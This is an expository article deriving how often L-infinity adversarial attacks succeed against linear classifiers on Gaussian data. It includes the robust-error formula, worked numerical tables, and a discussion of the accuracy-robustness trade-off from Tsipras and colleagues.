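# How often L-infinity attacks succeed against linear classifiers on Gaussian data

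## Adversarial examples, linear classifiers and Gaussian data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as pictures or emails, into classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier put it in the wrong class. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), two groups of researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against the simple classifiers in spam filters in 2004. About a decade later, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks, the many-layered models that recognise images.

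How often such an attack succeeds depends on the classifier, the data and how much the attacker may change the input. Nobody can normally compute the exact rate for a large neural network, but we can derive it with a little algebra for a linear classifier on normally distributed (Gaussian) data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) published the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved the pixel values in a picture of a panda up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The change was too faint to see, but it changed how GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified the picture. According to OpenAI's description, the attacker calculates the change to make the network classify the panda as a gibbon. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the network's confidence as 58% for "panda"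 before the change and 99% for "gibbon" after it.

### What the attacker may do

The input is a list of numbers x, one for each feature (such as a pixel value or a word count). The attacker adds a list δ of the same length, so the classifier receives x + δ. The only constraint in an L-infinity attack is that no coordinate of δ may exceed ε in absolute value. The perturbation budget ε is in the same units as the features.

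An L-infinity budget of ε limits how much each coordinate can change, but not how many can change. With a budget of 0.007, an attacker can shift every one of an image's 100,000 pixel values by 0.007, each in whichever direction does the most harm. With two features, the allowed inputs fill a square centred on x with sides of length 2ε. An L2 budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ, so spreading the change over more coordinates leaves less for each.

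Goodfellow and colleagues justified the per-coordinate cap by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they affect. This argument covers only very small budgets. In the same paper they used ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, which needed a different justification, that people can still read the altered digits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, concedes that neither the L-infinity nor the L2 budget is a perfect model of human perception. Both are useful because they define exactly what the attacker can do.

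### Linear classifiers and margins

A linear classifier has one weight for each feature. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Its answer is sign(w·x), which is +1 or −1. A spam filter of this kind might give the word "prize" a positive weight and a colleague's name a negative one, and flag an email when the score is above zero. Only the proportions between the weights affect the answer, because doubling every weight doubles every score without changing its sign.

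Let y be the true label, also +1 or −1. The margin is the label times the score, y(w·x). A score of −2 gives a margin of +2 if the true label is −1, so the answer is right, and a margin of −2 if the true label is +1, so the answer is wrong. A positive margin means a correct answer for either class, so the attacker tries to push a positive margin below zero.

### The two-class Gaussian model

An attack's success rate depends on the distribution of inputs. In the two-class Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ when y = +1 and −μ when y = −1. The vector μ contains the class means, one for each feature. Both classes share a covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal entries measure how much each feature varies around its mean and whose off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of features vary together. This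 model is usually written x | y ~ N(yμ, Σ).

The two classes form clouds of points with the same shape, centered on opposite sides of the origin. The clouds overlap, so even the best classifier mislabels some inputs from the +1 class that fall deep among those of the −1 class. Because the clouds mirror each other and the classes are equally common, a good boundary can pass through the origin, so the score needs no added constant.

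Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used the version in which the features are independent and have the same variance. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) allows any covariance matrix Σ. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) note in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that linear classifiers are known to minimise the probability of error in distinguishing two Gaussian classes when inputs are unperturbed, but that it is not immediately clear whether the same holds when an attacker is present.

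### Clean error, robust error and attack success rate

The clean error is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input nobody has touched:

clean error = P[ sign(w·x) ≠ y ].

The robust error is the probability that at least one allowed change leaves the input mislabelled:

robust error = P[ sign(w·(x + δ)) ≠ y for some δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

The attacker may leave an input unchanged, so inputs that the classifier already gets wrong count towards the robust error. The robust error is therefore never below the clean error, and the two are equal at ε = 0. The definition also assumes that the attacker knows all the weights and the true label. Real attackers often know less, in which case the robust error is an upper bound on the errors they can cause within the budget. Finally, the definition keeps y fixed however x changes. This is reasonable for a faint change to a photograph,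 but more questionable when ε is large compared with the distance between the classes.

What most people mean by the success of an attack is something else: of the inputs that the classifier had right, what share does the attacker turn into errors? That share is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = (robust error − clean error) / (1 − clean error).

Robust error and attack success rate can differ widely. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 inputs with no attacker present, and an attacker then flips 36 of the other 90. The classifier is now wrong on 46 of the 100 inputs, so its robust error is 46%, while the attack success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%. Now suppose a much worse classifier mislabels 40 of the 100 inputs without an attack, and the attacker flips 6 of the other 60. Its robust error is also 46%, but the attack success rate is only 10%. Judged by robust error alone,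 the two classifiers seem equally vulnerable, although the attacker caused six times as many new errors in the better one. It is just as easy to be misled by attack success rate alone, since a classifier with a low rate may have had little accuracy to lose.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) similarly splits the robust error into the clean error and a boundary error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that are classified correctly but are close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across. In the count above, it is 36% for the better classifier and 6% for the worse one.

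### One strong feature and many weak ones

The Gaussian model leaves the class means open, and the interesting behaviour appears when they are very unequal. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proposed a data set with one feature that predicts the label y fairly well and d others that barely predict it. The strong feature equals y with some probability p, for example 95%, and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normal with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small, and the weak features are independent given the label.

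A fully Gaussian version replaces the coin with a normal variable, so that the strong feature has mean yμ_R and standard deviation σ_R, with μ_R large compared with η. The vector of class means is then μ_R followed by d copies of η, and Σ is diagonal, with entries σ_R² followed by d ones. A coin that shows +1 or −1 keeps its sign under any budget below 1, so a classifier that relies on it alone is unaffected by such an attack. In the Gaussian version the strong feature still resists attack well, but not perfectly, because a normal variable sometimes lands so close to zero that even a small perturbation reverses its sign.

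Together, the weak features can predict the label better than the strong one. With 900 weak features and η = 0.1, any single feature has the same sign as the label about 54% of the time. Each feature has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label, and so does the average of all 900. But most of the random variation cancels in the average, which reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/30. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. According to Tsipras and colleagues, the average is right more than 99% of the time whenever η is at least 3/√d.

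With a budget of 0.2, a fifth of one feature's ordinary variation, the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. Because the shifts are all in the same direction, they don't cancel, and the average of the features moves by the full 0.2. Its expected value is now 0.1 towards the wrong class, and it has the right sign about 0.1% of the time. If each feature instead moved up or down by 0.2 at random, the shifts would mostly cancel, as the natural variation does, and the average would typically move by less than 0.01.

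With ε = 2η, as in this example, the attacked weak features have the same distribution as untouched weak features from the other class. Any ε above η is enough to make each weak feature point, on average, to the wrong label. A feature is therefore called non-robust if its class mean is smaller than ε. Whether a feature is non-robust depends on ε, so the 900 features above are non-robust at ε = 0.2 but robust at ε = 0.05.

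Training only for accuracy favors using such features, since each one adds a little information. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on their data set requires heavy reliance on these weak features, which lets an attacker control the classifier's output.

### The linear explanation of 2015

Goodfellow and colleagues first proposed that many small effects could add up to explain adversarial examples. They argued that linear behaviour with many input features is enough. The size of an L-infinity change is measured by its largest coordinate, so it stays the same as features are added, while its effect on a linear score can grow in proportion to their number. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps made worse by too little averaging or regularisation (methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely).

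They illustrated the point with logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear classifier, on images of handwritten 3s and 7s. The classifier mislabelled 1.6% of the original images and 99% under the worst attack with ε = 0.25. Because the clean error was so small, the attack success rate was also about 99%. The experiment shows that simple models can have this weakness too. It does not establish why deep networks have it, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that contradict the linear explanation.

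### Why researchers work with so simple a model

Linear classifiers on Gaussian data are appealing mainly because attack success rates can be calculated exactly. A formula gives the most damaging change to any input, without a search. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal, so the probability that this change causes an error also has a closed formula.

Neither step carries over to a deep network. Finding the worst change to a deep network's input is a hard optimisation problem, and Dobriban and colleagues point out that it lacks the favourable structure that makes ordinary training of large networks work. Researchers therefore run approximate attacks. A successful attack proves that the network has a weakness, but the network may still have one if the attack fails, because a better search might have found it. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound under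 weak attacks and then failed under stronger ones. Formal verification, which aims to prove that no allowed change alters the answer, is limited by the amount of computation it needs.

Schmidt and colleagues consider the simplicity of their models a strength. They argue that if classifiers trained on just enough data for high accuracy are already vulnerable on a mixture of two Gaussians, the same vulnerability in neural networks should be no surprise. The argument is persuasive about what can happen, but it doesn't establish how large the error rates would be on photographs, which don't follow a mixture of two Gaussians.

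The Gaussian model is still in use. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an exact expression for the accuracy of a linear classifier on Gaussian features. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) identifies the linear functions that reach the lowest possible robust error when the Euclidean length of the perturbation is limited.

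## The formula for how often an attack succeeds

The robust error of a linear classifier on Gaussian data is

robust error = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − w·μ) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Here ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + … is the L1 norm of the weights, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is about 16%, and Φ(−2) is about 2.3%. To derive the formula, we find the perturbation that lowers the margin most, then calculate how often the margin is smaller than that drop.

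### The worst perturbation

Adding δ to the input changes the margin from y(w·x) to y(w·x) + y(w·δ). The attacker controls only the second term, which is a sum with one entry, y·wᵢ·δᵢ, for each feature. Each coordinate has its own cap, so the attacker can make every entry as negative as possible without giving anything up elsewhere. An entry can't go below −ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the opposite sign to y·wᵢ. The worst perturbation is therefore

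δ = −yε·sign(w),

and it lowers the margin by ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + …, which is exactly ε‖w‖₁.

If a classifier has three features with weights 3, −1 and 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 attacks an input from the +1 class by lowering the first and third features by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2. The margin falls by 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, which is 0.2 times the L1 norm of 4.5. An input that started with a margin of 0.8 ends at −0.1 and is misclassified, but no attack within the budget can misclassify an input that started at 1.

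The attack turns a correct answer into an error exactly when the margin lies between 0 and ε‖w‖₁. (A margin of exactly ε‖w‖₁ puts the attacked input on the boundary, which has probability zero for Gaussian data.) Equivalently, the margin divided by ‖w‖₁ lies between 0 and the budget ε. Zhao derives |w·x|/‖w‖₁ as the distance from an input x to the boundary, measured by the largest change in any coordinate. For a correctly classified input, this distance is the smallest budget that can cause an error.

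### Why one gradient step is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda picture with the fast gradient sign method. The method computes the slope of the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, with respect to each input coordinate. It then keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

In logistic regression the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss always falls as the margin grows, so its gradient with respect to the input is −y·w times a positive number that varies from input to input. Taking signs removes that number, so the step is −yε·sign(w), which is the worst perturbation from above. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call their method exact for logistic regression. It is also exact for any other loss that strictly decreases with the margin of a linear classifier and has a nonzero slope.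 A second step would achieve nothing, because the first uses up the budget in every coordinate where w is nonzero and the gradient has the same signs at the new point.

In a deep network, the signs of the gradient can change as the input moves, so one step may miss the worst point. The usual remedy is projected gradient descent, which Zhao describes as a series of smaller steps. The attacker recomputes the gradient after each step and pulls the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Goodfellow and colleagues' single step made a maxout network, a type of multi-layer network, misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits at ε = 0.25. That figure is only a lower bound on the network's robust error, whereas for a linear classifier with two classes the single step gives the exact robust error.

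The worst perturbation depends on the input only through its label. An attacker can therefore prepare two patterns, −ε·sign(w) for the +1 class and +ε·sign(w) for the −1 class, and add the right one to any input. The attacker needs to know the signs of the weights, but not their sizes or the data's distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the pattern for their classifier of 3s and 7s, and noted that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between the two digits.

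Adding the same pattern to every input in a class shifts the class's distribution without changing its shape. The class mean moves from yμ to y(μ − ε·sign(w)), and the robust error equals the clean error on the shifted data. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* contains the more general result that, for any classifier, the clean error after an allowed shift of the class means is a lower bound on the robust error. This holds because the attacker can always choose to move every input in a class by the same amount. Choosing a different direction for each input often works better against a curved boundary, but it gives no advantage against a linear one, so the clean error after the best fixed shift equals the robust error.

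### From the margin to the error rate

Multiplying each input x by its label y maps the −1 class's distribution onto the +1 class's, so y·x has the distribution N(μ, Σ) in both classes. The margin is a weighted sum of the coordinates of y·x, so it is also normal, with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. When the features are independent, the variance is w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + …, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise on feature i. We write σ_w for the margin's standard deviation, √(wᵀΣw).

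The classifier is wrong under attack when the margin is below ε‖w‖₁. Subtracting the mean from both sides and dividing by the standard deviation leaves a standard normal variable on one side and (ε‖w‖₁ − w·μ)/σ_w on the other, which gives the formula at the head of this section. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean error, Φ(−w·μ/σ_w). The attack success rate follows from the two:

attack success rate = [ Φ((ε‖w‖₁ − w·μ)/σ_w) − Φ(−w·μ/σ_w) ] / Φ(w·μ/σ_w).

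When all features are independent with the same noise σ, σ_w is σ times the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂. The robust error then depends on w·μ/(σ‖w‖₂), which measures how well the classifier separates the classes, minus ε‖w‖₁/(σ‖w‖₂), which measures how far the attacker can shrink that separation. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses this case, and its proofs about how much data a robust classifier needs reduce to bounding these two ratios.

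### A running example

In this example, one strong feature has mean μ_R = 1 and noise σ_R = 0.5, and d = 100 weak features each have mean η = 0.3 and unit noise. All the features are independent given the label. The budget is ε = 0.6, twice η, so the weak features are non-robust, while the strong feature's mean is still well above the budget.

The simplest classifier to analyse puts a weight of 1 on the strong feature and 0 on each of the other hundred features. Then ‖w‖₁ = 1, w·μ = 1 and σ_w = 0.5. The clean error is Φ(−1/0.5) = Φ(−2) = 2.3%. The robust error is Φ((0.6 − 1)/0.5) = Φ(−0.8) = 21.2%. The attack success rate is (21.2 − 2.3)/(100 − 2.3) = 19.4%.

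The attack moves the mean of the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which is only 0.8 standard deviations from zero. It succeeds on almost one in five of the inputs the classifier originally got right, even though the budget is smaller than the class mean and the classifier uses no features that are non-robust by the definition above.

Other budgets give the following rates for the same classifier.

| Budget ε | Robust error | Attack success rate |
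|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 11.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.6 | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| 0.8 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| 1.5 | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| 2.0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

### The curve of error against budget

The robust error follows an S-shaped curve as the budget grows, and two numbers determine the whole curve. The error starts at the clean error, rises slowly at first, then more steeply, and flattens out as it approaches 100%.

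One is ε₅₀, the budget at which the robust error reaches one half. Φ equals one half at zero, so ε₅₀ is the budget that makes the numerator vanish:

ε₅₀ = w·μ / ‖w‖₁.

At this budget, ε₅₀, the attack reduces the average margin to zero. ε₅₀ doesn't depend on the noise. If every weight has the same sign as its feature's class mean, ε₅₀ is an average of the sizes of the class means, weighted by the absolute values of the classifier's weights, so it can't exceed the size of the largest class mean. In the running example that limit is 1. The classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it, and putting any weight on the weak features lowers ε₅₀.

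The other number is the ratio ‖w‖₁/σ_w, which sets the steepness. Substituting ε₅₀ into the formula gives

robust error = Φ( (ε − ε₅₀) · ‖w‖₁/σ_w ).

The curve is steepest at ε₅₀, where its slope is about 0.4 times ‖w‖₁/σ_w. In the example the ratio is 2, so the steepest slope is about 0.8. Raising the budget by the last 0.1 before ε₅₀ adds 7.9 percentage points of error, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 1.3. A test at one small budget can therefore be a poor guide to the error at a budget a few times larger.

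An input's margin divided by ‖w‖₁ is the budget needed to break that input, and it is negative if the classifier is already wrong. These budgets are normally distributed with mean ε₅₀ and standard deviation σ_w/‖w‖₁, and the S-curve gives the fraction of them that lie below ε. About two thirds lie within one standard deviation of ε₅₀, which in the example is between 0.5 and 1.5.

If two classifiers have the same ε₅₀, the one with the larger ‖w‖₁/σ_w has the steeper curve. It makes fewer errors at every budget below ε₅₀ and more errors at every budget above it, because the budgets needed to misclassify its inputs are clustered more closely around ε₅₀.

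### Other ways of measuring the perturbation

The L1 norm appears because the attacker's budget is a cap on each coordinate. For a budget in some other norm, the most the attacker can take from the margin is ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm: the largest value of w·z over all vectors z whose norm is at most 1. Dobriban and colleagues use this general version, and nothing else in the formula changes:

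robust error = Φ( (ε‖w‖\* − w·μ) / σ_w ).

If the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ, the attacker changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker puts all of it on the feature whose weight has the largest absolute value, and the dual norm is that absolute value. For the weights 3, −1 and 0.5, the dual norm is 4.5 under a per-coordinate budget, about 3.2 under a Euclidean one and 3 under a budget on the sum.

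How strong an attacker is at a given ε depends on the norm. A perturbation that moves each of d coordinates by ε has a Euclidean length of ε√d. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* allows a Euclidean budget of this size, so the term subtracted from w·μ becomes ε√d‖w‖₂. This is at least as large as ε‖w‖₁, and the two are equal only when all the weights have the same absolute value. When a single feature has all the weight, the same ε has the same effect in every norm. The strong-feature classifier, for example, has a dual norm of 1 in all three cases, and its robust error at ε = 0.6 is 21.2% in each.

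### Unequal classes and a threshold

When one class is more common than the other, it can pay to move the boundary away from the origin. Suppose a share π of inputs belongs to the +1 class and the classifier answers +1 when w·x exceeds a threshold c. The worst perturbation is the same as before, since a constant doesn't affect which direction lowers the margin fastest. But the average margin is now w·μ − c in the +1 class and w·μ + c in the −1 class, so each class has its own error rate:

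robust error = π·Φ((ε‖w‖₁ − w·μ + c)/σ_w) + (1 − π)·Φ((ε‖w‖₁ − w·μ − c)/σ_w).

Dobriban and colleagues derive this for unit noise and weights of unit length, and write the bias as b instead of −c. The curve is now a weighted average of two equally steep S-curves, one centred at (w·μ − c)/‖w‖₁ and the other at (w·μ + c)/‖w‖₁. In general, the overall error no longer reaches one half at w·μ/‖w‖₁.

Suppose only 20% of inputs in the running example belong to the +1 class, and the classifier still uses only the strong feature. With no attacker, the best threshold is about 0.17, which gives a clean error of 1.7% and a robust error of 16.6% at ε = 0.6. To find the best threshold under attack, Dobriban and colleagues treat the problem as ordinary classification with each class mean moved towards the other by ε. Here that replaces 1 with 0.4 and raises the best threshold to about 0.43. The robust error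 falls to 14.4%, but the clean error rises to 2.7%.

At the higher threshold, the classifier is wrong under attack on 53% of inputs from the rare class and 5% of inputs from the common class, a difference the overall figure doesn't show. If the rare class matters most, as with fraudulent payments or malicious files, the threshold with the lowest overall robust error may be a bad choice.

### Where the Gaussian assumption enters

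The derivation up to the size of the margin shift holds for any data. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* proves that an attack can change a linear classifier's answer exactly when ε‖w‖\* is at least |w·x|, without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed. Dobriban and colleagues apply the same shift to finite data sets, where the worst-case loss on each example is the ordinary loss with ε‖w‖\* subtracted from the margin. A linear classifier's robust error under L-infinity attacks can therefore be measured exactly on any labelled test set by counting the examples whose margin is below ε‖w‖₁.

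The Gaussian assumption is needed only to turn that count into Φ, but the result can depend heavily on it. Tsipras and colleagues used a coin as their strong feature. If the coin is right 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only the coin has a robust error of 5% for every budget below 1 and 100% for every budget above 1, so its error curve is a single jump instead of an S. The classifier's margin is always +1 or −1, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.44. Putting those values into the Gaussian formula at ε = 0.6 would give a robust error of about 25%, five times the true figure.

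The formula can also underestimate the error. If we know only the margin's mean and variance, the best available guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which says that the probability of falling t standard deviations or more below the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). For the strong-feature classifier in the running example, t is 0.8 at ε = 0.6, and the bound on the robust error is 61%, compared with 21.2% under the Gaussian assumption. The bound on the clean error is 20%, compared with 2.3%. The expression for ε₅₀ depends less on the Gaussian assumption, because it requires only that the margin's median equal its mean, as it does for any symmetric distribution.

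## The effect of weight on non-robust features

The strong-feature classifier in the running example gives the hundred weak features no weight. It mislabels 2.3% of clean inputs and 21.2% of inputs under an attack with ε = 0.6. Moving weight to the weak features can remove almost all the clean errors, but it also lets an attack with the same ε succeed nearly every time.

### The weak share

Only the proportions between the weights matter, so we can scale them until ‖w‖₁ = 1. If the weak share is s, the strong feature then has weight 1 − s and each of the d weak features has weight s/d. The mean margin is (1−s)μ_R + sη, the variance is (1−s)²σ_R² + s²/d, and the formula for the robust error becomes

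robust error = Φ( (ε − (1−s)μ_R − sη) / √((1−s)²σ_R² + s²/d) ).

With the L1 norm fixed at 1, the attack lowers every margin by exactly ε, whatever the weak share. A classifier that relies on weak features doesn't give the attacker a bigger push. It has a smaller average margin to begin with, and that average is also ε₅₀:

ε₅₀ = (1−s)μ_R + sη = μ_R − s(μ_R − η).

As s goes from 0 to 1, ε₅₀ falls linearly from μ_R to η. In the running example, ε₅₀ = 1 − 0.7s, so moving a tenth of the total weight to the weak features lowers ε₅₀ by 0.07.

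The margin's standard deviation also falls as the weak share s rises, from 0.5 at s = 0 to about 0.25 at s = 0.5 and 0.1 at s = 1, because the random variation of a hundred independent features largely cancels. A smaller average margin hurts the classifier and less noise usually helps it, so the effect of the weak share depends on which change matters more at a given budget.

The formula assumes that all weak features have the same weight. Tsipras and colleagues justify this by symmetry in their own model. Because the weak features are interchangeable, replacing two unequal weights with their average leaves the mean margin unchanged and reduces the noise. If a classifier instead put all its weight on one weak feature, s would still be 1 and ε₅₀ would still be 0.3, but the margin's standard deviation would rise from 0.1 to 1 and the clean error from 0.13% to 38%. The robust error at ε = 0.6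 would fall from 99.9% to 62%, however, because a noisier margin is more often large enough to stay positive after the attack.

### A budget larger than the weak features' mean

At ε = 0.6, twice η, the classifiers in the running example have these error rates.

| Weak share s | ε₅₀ | Clean error | Robust error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.3% | 21.2% | 19.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.4% | 27.5% | 26.4% |
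| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.54% | 42.2% | 41.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.056% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 30/34 ≈ 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.016% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.13% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The classifier with s = 30/34 is the most accurate on clean data. Clean error depends only on the mean margin divided by its standard deviation, and this ratio is largest when each weight is proportional to the feature's class mean divided by its variance. That gives a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 for the strong feature and 0.3 for each weak one, or 30 for the weak features in total. The weak features therefore hold 30/34, or 88%, of the total weight, even though the strong feature has about 13 times the weight of any one of them.

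This classifier misclassifies about one in 6,400 clean inputs, compared with one in 44 for the classifier that uses only the strong feature. Under attack, it is right only 2% of the time and the strong-feature classifier is right 79% of the time, so someone who compared the two only on clean data would choose the less robust one.

The robust error rises slowly at first. Moving the first quarter of the weight to the non-robust features raises it by 6 percentage points, while moving the third quarter raises it by 38. The increase is steep around s = 4/7, where ε₅₀ falls to the budget. Beyond that point the average margin under attack is negative, so the cancellation of noise that made the classifier accurate now increases the robust error, because fewer inputs have enough favorable noise to stay correctly classified. From s = 30/34 to s = 1 both errors increase, so there is no longer a trade-off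 between them.

*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (2022) analyses a similar model with one strongly predictive feature and many weakly predictive ones. The optimal support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to separate the classes with a wide margin, relies more on the weak features than on the strong one. Its clean accuracy is over 99%, but its robust accuracy is below 0.2% when the attack budget is at least twice the weak features' mean.

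Real data show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier in the ordinary way to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. It classified 92% of clean test images correctly, but only 15% under an attack with ε = 0.2 (pixel values range from 0 to 1). They then ranked the pixels by how strongly each correlated with the label and trained new classifiers on only the top-ranked ones. Beyond a certain point, adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy and lowered accuracy under attack. Pixels are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the percentages in the table.

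### A budget smaller than the weak features' mean

At ε = 0.2, the same classifiers rank quite differently.

| Weak share s | Clean error | Robust error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.54% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.056% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 30/34 ≈ 0.88 | 0.016% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 0.13% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Putting some weight on the weak features now lowers the robust error as well as the clean error. Even the classifier that is most accurate on clean data has an error of 4.3% under attack, compared with 5.5% for the strong feature alone. Only a classifier that ignores the strong feature does much worse.

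Raising s from 0 to 0.5 moves half the weight and cuts the noise roughly in half at any budget, but the effect on errors depends on the budget. At ε = 0.2, the mean margin left after the attack falls from 0.8 to 0.45, which is proportionally slightly less than the drop in noise, so errors become rarer. At ε = 0.6, the remaining margin falls from 0.4 to 0.05, which is proportionally much more than the drop in noise, so errors become more common.

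Each classifier therefore beats the strong feature alone only up to some budget, which is about 0.29 for s = 0.5, about 0.22 for s = 30/34, and 0.125 for s = 1. All three budgets are below η = 0.3. Once ε exceeds η, the best linear classifier gives the weak features no weight, as Dobriban and colleagues prove for equally noisy features.

At ε = 0.2, a classifier that ignores the weak features makes more errors both with and without an attack. The attack reduces each weak feature's mean from 0.3 to 0.1, which still points to the right class. Zhao's summary of the standard example, that every robust classifier must ignore the weak features and accept lower clean accuracy, is therefore right for large budgets but wrong at this one. Zhao also gives a better rule, that a feature must remain predictive after the allowed perturbation.

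The attack success rates in the last table hardly change between s = 0 and s = 0.5, although the robust error falls by almost a third. The attacker flips about the same share of correct answers in both cases, but the classifier with s = 0.5 makes fewer errors on clean data.

### Useful features that an attack can reverse

The weak features matter to a classifier only in combination, so it helps to define robustness for combinations of coordinates. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f of the input, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x). The feature is robust if this average stays positive when the attacker chooses the worst allowed change to each input. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on clean inputs and a negative one under attack.

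For a single weak coordinate, this agrees with the condition that ε exceeds η. We can also treat the average of all hundred weak coordinates as one feature. In the running example, its usefulness is 0.95, slightly higher than the strong feature's 0.89. An attack with ε = 0.6 reduces the strong feature's usefulness to 0.36 and the average's to −0.95.

The definition has the awkward consequence that adding noise to a robust feature can make it non-robust. Adding 0.01 times each of a hundred noise coordinates, all unrelated to the label, to the strong feature leaves its class mean at 1 and raises its variance only from 0.25 to 0.26. But its L1 norm doubles to 2, so an attack with ε = 0.6 can shift the sum by 1.2 and reduce its mean to −0.2. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, although all its information about the label comes from a robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge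 that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that their experiments rule out this explanation for non-robust features in images.

### The model of Tsipras and colleagues

The tables cover only linear classifiers that give every weak feature the same weight, but Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in their data model, no classifier can combine the accuracy of the weak features with the robustness of the strong one.

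Their model differs from the running example only in its strong feature, which equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise.

A classifier that ignores the coin and averages the weak features has a clean accuracy of Φ(η√d). When η = 3/√d, this is 99.9%, and an attack with ε = 2η reduces it to 0.1%. In the running example, η is 3/√100 = 0.3 and ε is 0.6, so the bottom row of the first table also describes this classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training of a support vector machine produces a classifier with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

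An earlier paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), also found that an accurate linear classifier can be fragile. In one of its tasks, a linear classifier can avoid all errors only by relying on a feature of very small magnitude. An attacker can defeat even the most robust of these error-free classifiers by moving an input a Euclidean distance of only 0.1. With 2,500 dimensions, random noise must be at least 15 times as large to do the same. That feature is fragile because it is small, whereas the weak features in the newer model are as large as the others but barely related to the label.

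### Why no classifier can be both accurate and robust there

Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues states that if a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and ε is at least 2η, its robust accuracy is at most

δp/(1 − p).

One attack is enough to prove this. It leaves the strong feature unchanged and subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. The attacked weak features then have the same distribution as clean ones from the other class, so no classifier can detect the attack from the weak features alone.

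An input is "agreeing" if its strong feature has the sign of the class whose distribution the weak features follow, and "conflicting" if it has the opposite sign. On clean data the weak features follow the true class's distribution, so a share p of inputs agree and 1 − p conflict. Under attack the weak features follow the wrong class's distribution, which reverses the proportions. A share p now conflict, because their strong feature is right, and 1 − p agree.

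Now let A be the probability that the classifier answers against both kinds of feature on an agreeing input, and B the probability that it sides with the strong feature on a conflicting one. A and B are the same with and without the attack, because agreeing inputs have the same distribution in both cases, and so do conflicting ones. On clean data, answering against both is always wrong, and so is siding with the strong feature in a conflict. Under attack, both are right. This gives

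clean error = pA + (1 − p)B,

accuracy under this attack = (1 − p)A + pB.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p²A/(1 − p) + pB. Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so this product is at least the accuracy under the attack. The clean error is at most δ, so the accuracy under this attack is at most pδ/(1 − p). The accuracy under the worst attack can't be higher, which proves the theorem.

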